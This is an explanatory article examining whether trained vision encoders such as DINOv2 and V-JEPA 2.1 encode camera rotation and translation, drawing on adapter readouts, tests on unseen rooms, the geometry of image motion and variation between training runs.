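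A low adapter score also doesn't mean that an encoder lacks information about camera motion. Nordström and colleagues trained larger readouts that compare frames by attention. On ScanNet++, Poincar3 scored 48.7 out of 100 for camera pose and DINOv3 scored 9.4, on the same kind of scale as Yin and colleagues used. Subtracting one vector from another evidently misses much of the information in Poincar3, which becomes available only when a readout compares the views.

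### Pairs with nothing in common

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the adapter depends on objects that appear in both frames. In 12-Scenes, they used depth measurements to find frame pairs in which fewer than 0.1% of the points visible in one frame fell inside the other. Nine of the ten scenes had such pairs in the test set, 7,338 in total. On these pairs, $R^2$ was positive in five scenes for V-JEPA 2.1 and in four for DINOv2. In the best scene, it was 0.80 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.71 for DINOv2.

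The median rotation error over all these pairs was 20.4° for V-JEPA 2.1 and 21.8° for DINOv2, compared with 68.1° for a baseline that always predicts the average training movement. So the readout can work without shared content, though not in every room.

This rules out matching parts of one frame with parts of the other, which the adapter couldn't do anyway because it processes each frame separately. The more serious alternative is that the adapter has learned the room's layout. It assigns six numbers, $q(z) = W\varphi(z)$, to each frame. If the window is at a heading of 40° and the door at 130°, the adapter can learn $q$ for each view and subtract one from the other. This requires training frames with similar views of the window and the door, but the two frames being compared don't need to overlap. Luo and colleagues could likewise read position and heading in a virtual room, even from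 untrained networks.

Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict each frame's absolute pose, and it failed badly ($R^2$ −3.36). They argue from this that DINOv2 encodes relations between views rather than locations in a scene. But for turns about the vertical axis, any $q$ that works must equal the camera's heading in the room plus a constant, so the failure more likely comes from how that network was set up and trained.

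Because the adapter computes $q$ from a single frame, it also has to fail somewhere on a full circle. If a camera turns 90° to the left four times on the spot, $q$ should rise by 90° each time, but the last picture is the same as the first, so $q$ must return to its starting value. Probes for a circular variable avoid this problem by predicting a sine and a cosine, which an adapter that reads turns from simple differences can't do.

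### New rooms

Chen and colleagues trained adapters on up to 553 ScanNet rooms and tested them on 62 others, which the adapters could not have learned during training. With 25 training rooms, $R^2$ for rotation was positive in roughly 30% to 35% of the test rooms. With 553, it was positive in 53% to 55%. DINOv2, V-JEPA 2.1 and DUSt3R, one of the encoders trained on 3D geometry, all showed this improvement. Results were worse for translation than for rotation with every training set of at least ten rooms.

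This is the best evidence that part of the code is shared between rooms, although the readout still failed in almost half of them. Separate scores for the three kinds of rotation would help, because a positive average over all of them could come largely from the two kinds of tilt. Tilting the camera down replaces ceiling with floor in any room, and tilting it sideways makes the walls slant, so an encoder that registers floors and slanted lines could supply both angles from single pictures. A turn to the left or right is harder to read, because nothing in a single picture of an unknown room determines which way the camera faces. The readout would have to use something like the horizontal position of the main objects, which helps only while they stay in view.

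### Turning and moving

The difference between rotation and translation has a geometric explanation. Consider a point at horizontal position $u$ in the picture, measured from the centre, and let $f$ be the focal length in pixels. A small turn $\omega$ about the camera's vertical axis shifts the point by

$$\Big(f + \frac{u^2}{f}\Big)\,\omega,$$

while a small sideways movement $v$ shifts it by

$$\frac{f\,v}{Z},$$

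where $Z$ is the point's depth. Only the second formula contains the depth.

With a focal length of 500 pixels, a turn of 2° shifts everything near the centre of the image by about 17 pixels. Moving 10 cm sideways shifts a chair 1 metre away by 50 pixels and a wall 5 metres away by 10. A fixed readout can therefore handle turns the same way in every room, but to recover a translation it must also account for how far away things are.

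Distance has a further ambiguity. Moving the camera 10 cm in a room produces the same image shifts as moving it 20 cm in the same room scaled to twice the size, so image motion alone can't distinguish the two. An encoder can do so only if it has some information about scale, such as the usual size of a chair.

In a search over 3,328 adapter configurations for DINOv2, the rotation readout beat guessing the mean in 88% of cases, while the readout of translation (how far the camera moved) did so in only 27%. The translation readout also varied six times as much between runs of the same configuration. With a well-chosen configuration, translation did as well as rotation on the three test scenes ($R^2$ of 0.63 and 0.59). The two therefore differ in how reliably they can be read. A readout fitted to a particular room can learn that room's typical depths.

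### Navigation by vector addition

If camera movements correspond to steps in the adapted space, one can predict the destination by adding a step. Chen and colleagues computed

$$\hat g = \varphi(z_t) + W^{\dagger}\,\Delta P,$$

where $W^{\dagger}\Delta P$ is the smallest step that $W$ reads as the requested movement. They then found the frame of the video whose adapted activation was closest to $\hat g$ and checked its pose. A result counted as a hit if a combined measure of position and rotation error was below 0.5, which allows about half a metre or 29°.

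With DINOv2 on three scenes, the hit rate was 74.1%, compared with 52.3% for returning the starting frame. The median rotation error fell from 21.2° to 7.7°, but the mean error rose from 21.6° to 23.9°. The method usually ended up closer to the target, but a minority of results were far away.

The result also depended on dimensions unrelated to the requested step. When Chen and colleagues compared frames using only the six dimensions that $W$ reads, the hit rate was lower than if they had simply returned the starting frame. The other dimensions stay the same as in the starting frame, and probably help by keeping the search among similar-looking frames.

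In 31 unseen rooms, the method beat the starting frame in 58% to 68% of rooms, but adapters with random weights did so in 42% to 81%. After refitting only the linear step on poses from the new room, the trained adapters beat the starting frame in 87% to 97% of rooms and the random ones in at most 42%, so something in the trained adapters carries over to new rooms. The gain was small, though. With a stricter limit of 0.1, the average hit rate was 11.0% for the starting frame and 13.3% to 14.2% for the refitted adapters.

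The encoder never receives the changed vector, so navigation can't show that it uses camera motion.

### What an adapter can supply by itself

Suppose a camera moves along a corridor and the activation is a single number, the cube of the camera's distance from the door. At 1, 2 and 3 metres, the activation is 1, 8 and 27. Equal camera steps change it by 7 and then by 19, so multiplying the change by a fixed number cannot recover the distance moved. An adapter that takes the cube root produces equal steps, including at positions not used to fit it. The adapter adds even spacing to the order and continuity already present in the activation.

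If the activations at the same positions are instead 40, 3 and 17, with no pattern, a flexible adapter can memorise that they stand for 1, 2 and 3 metres, and the steps again come out equal. The equal spacing then comes entirely from the adapter, which will fail at 2.5 metres. Testing at new positions rules out this kind of memorisation, but an adapter that takes the cube root would still pass.

Chen and colleagues prove more generally that some adapter can remove all the curvature if a smooth encoder gives every pose in a region its own activation and any small movement changes that activation. A successful adapter is therefore almost guaranteed to exist, so its existence alone is not evidence that the encoder supplied the structure. But a small adapter worked on new frames, and the same adapter failed on an untrained encoder, where $R^2$ was −0.12. These results are evidence that the trained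 DINOv2 supplied much of the structure in the three scenes.

Some of the structure comes from the form of the readout. For three frames $a$, $b$ and $c$, the movements always add up,

$$\big(q_c - q_b\big) + \big(q_b - q_a\big) = q_c - q_a,$$

whatever the encoder or the adapter. The label-free approach of the previous section therefore couldn't use this rule to find the right readout, because every candidate satisfies it.

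Fitted maps are also a poor basis for ranking encoders. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) generated data from a known network, then used a learned linear map to fit each of several candidate networks to the data. Even with millions of data points, the network that had generated the data ranked first less than 80% of the time.

The adapter's $R^2$ also varies between training runs of the encoder. Chen and colleagues trained DINOv2 from scratch four times with identical settings on a 20-minute video of a walk through Amsterdam. The shared-neighbour score was between 0.38 and 0.40 each time, but the adapter's $R^2$ was 0.08, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.35, and the best layer ranged from the first to the ninth. Each $R^2$ is an average over 15 adapter runs, so the variation comes mostly from the encoders.

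Training therefore reliably gives nearby poses similar activations, but whether the motion between them can be read out depends heavily on chance. A difference of 0.2 between two encoders may be due to chance if each was trained only once. For example, a version trained without one of DINOv2's main objectives scored 0.31 at its first layer, higher than three of the four complete runs. The standard DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, reached 0.61, well above the range of these runs. More varied data is a likely reason, though the Amsterdam video was also filmed outdoors, unlike the test scenes.

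These experiments answer Poincaré's question only in part. The adapter learns from measured camera poses, which a motionless observer wouldn't have. The rooms are also static, so every change in the picture comes from the camera, and the experiments don't test whether an encoder separates changes of position from other changes. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at such a test with three videos in which people move about. After training on 15 other videos and then on the first part of the test video, the adapter reached an $R^2$ of 0.35 to 0.68 for rotation, but $R^2$ for translation was negative in every run. Four of the five training videos with moving people showed the same people in the same office as the test videos.
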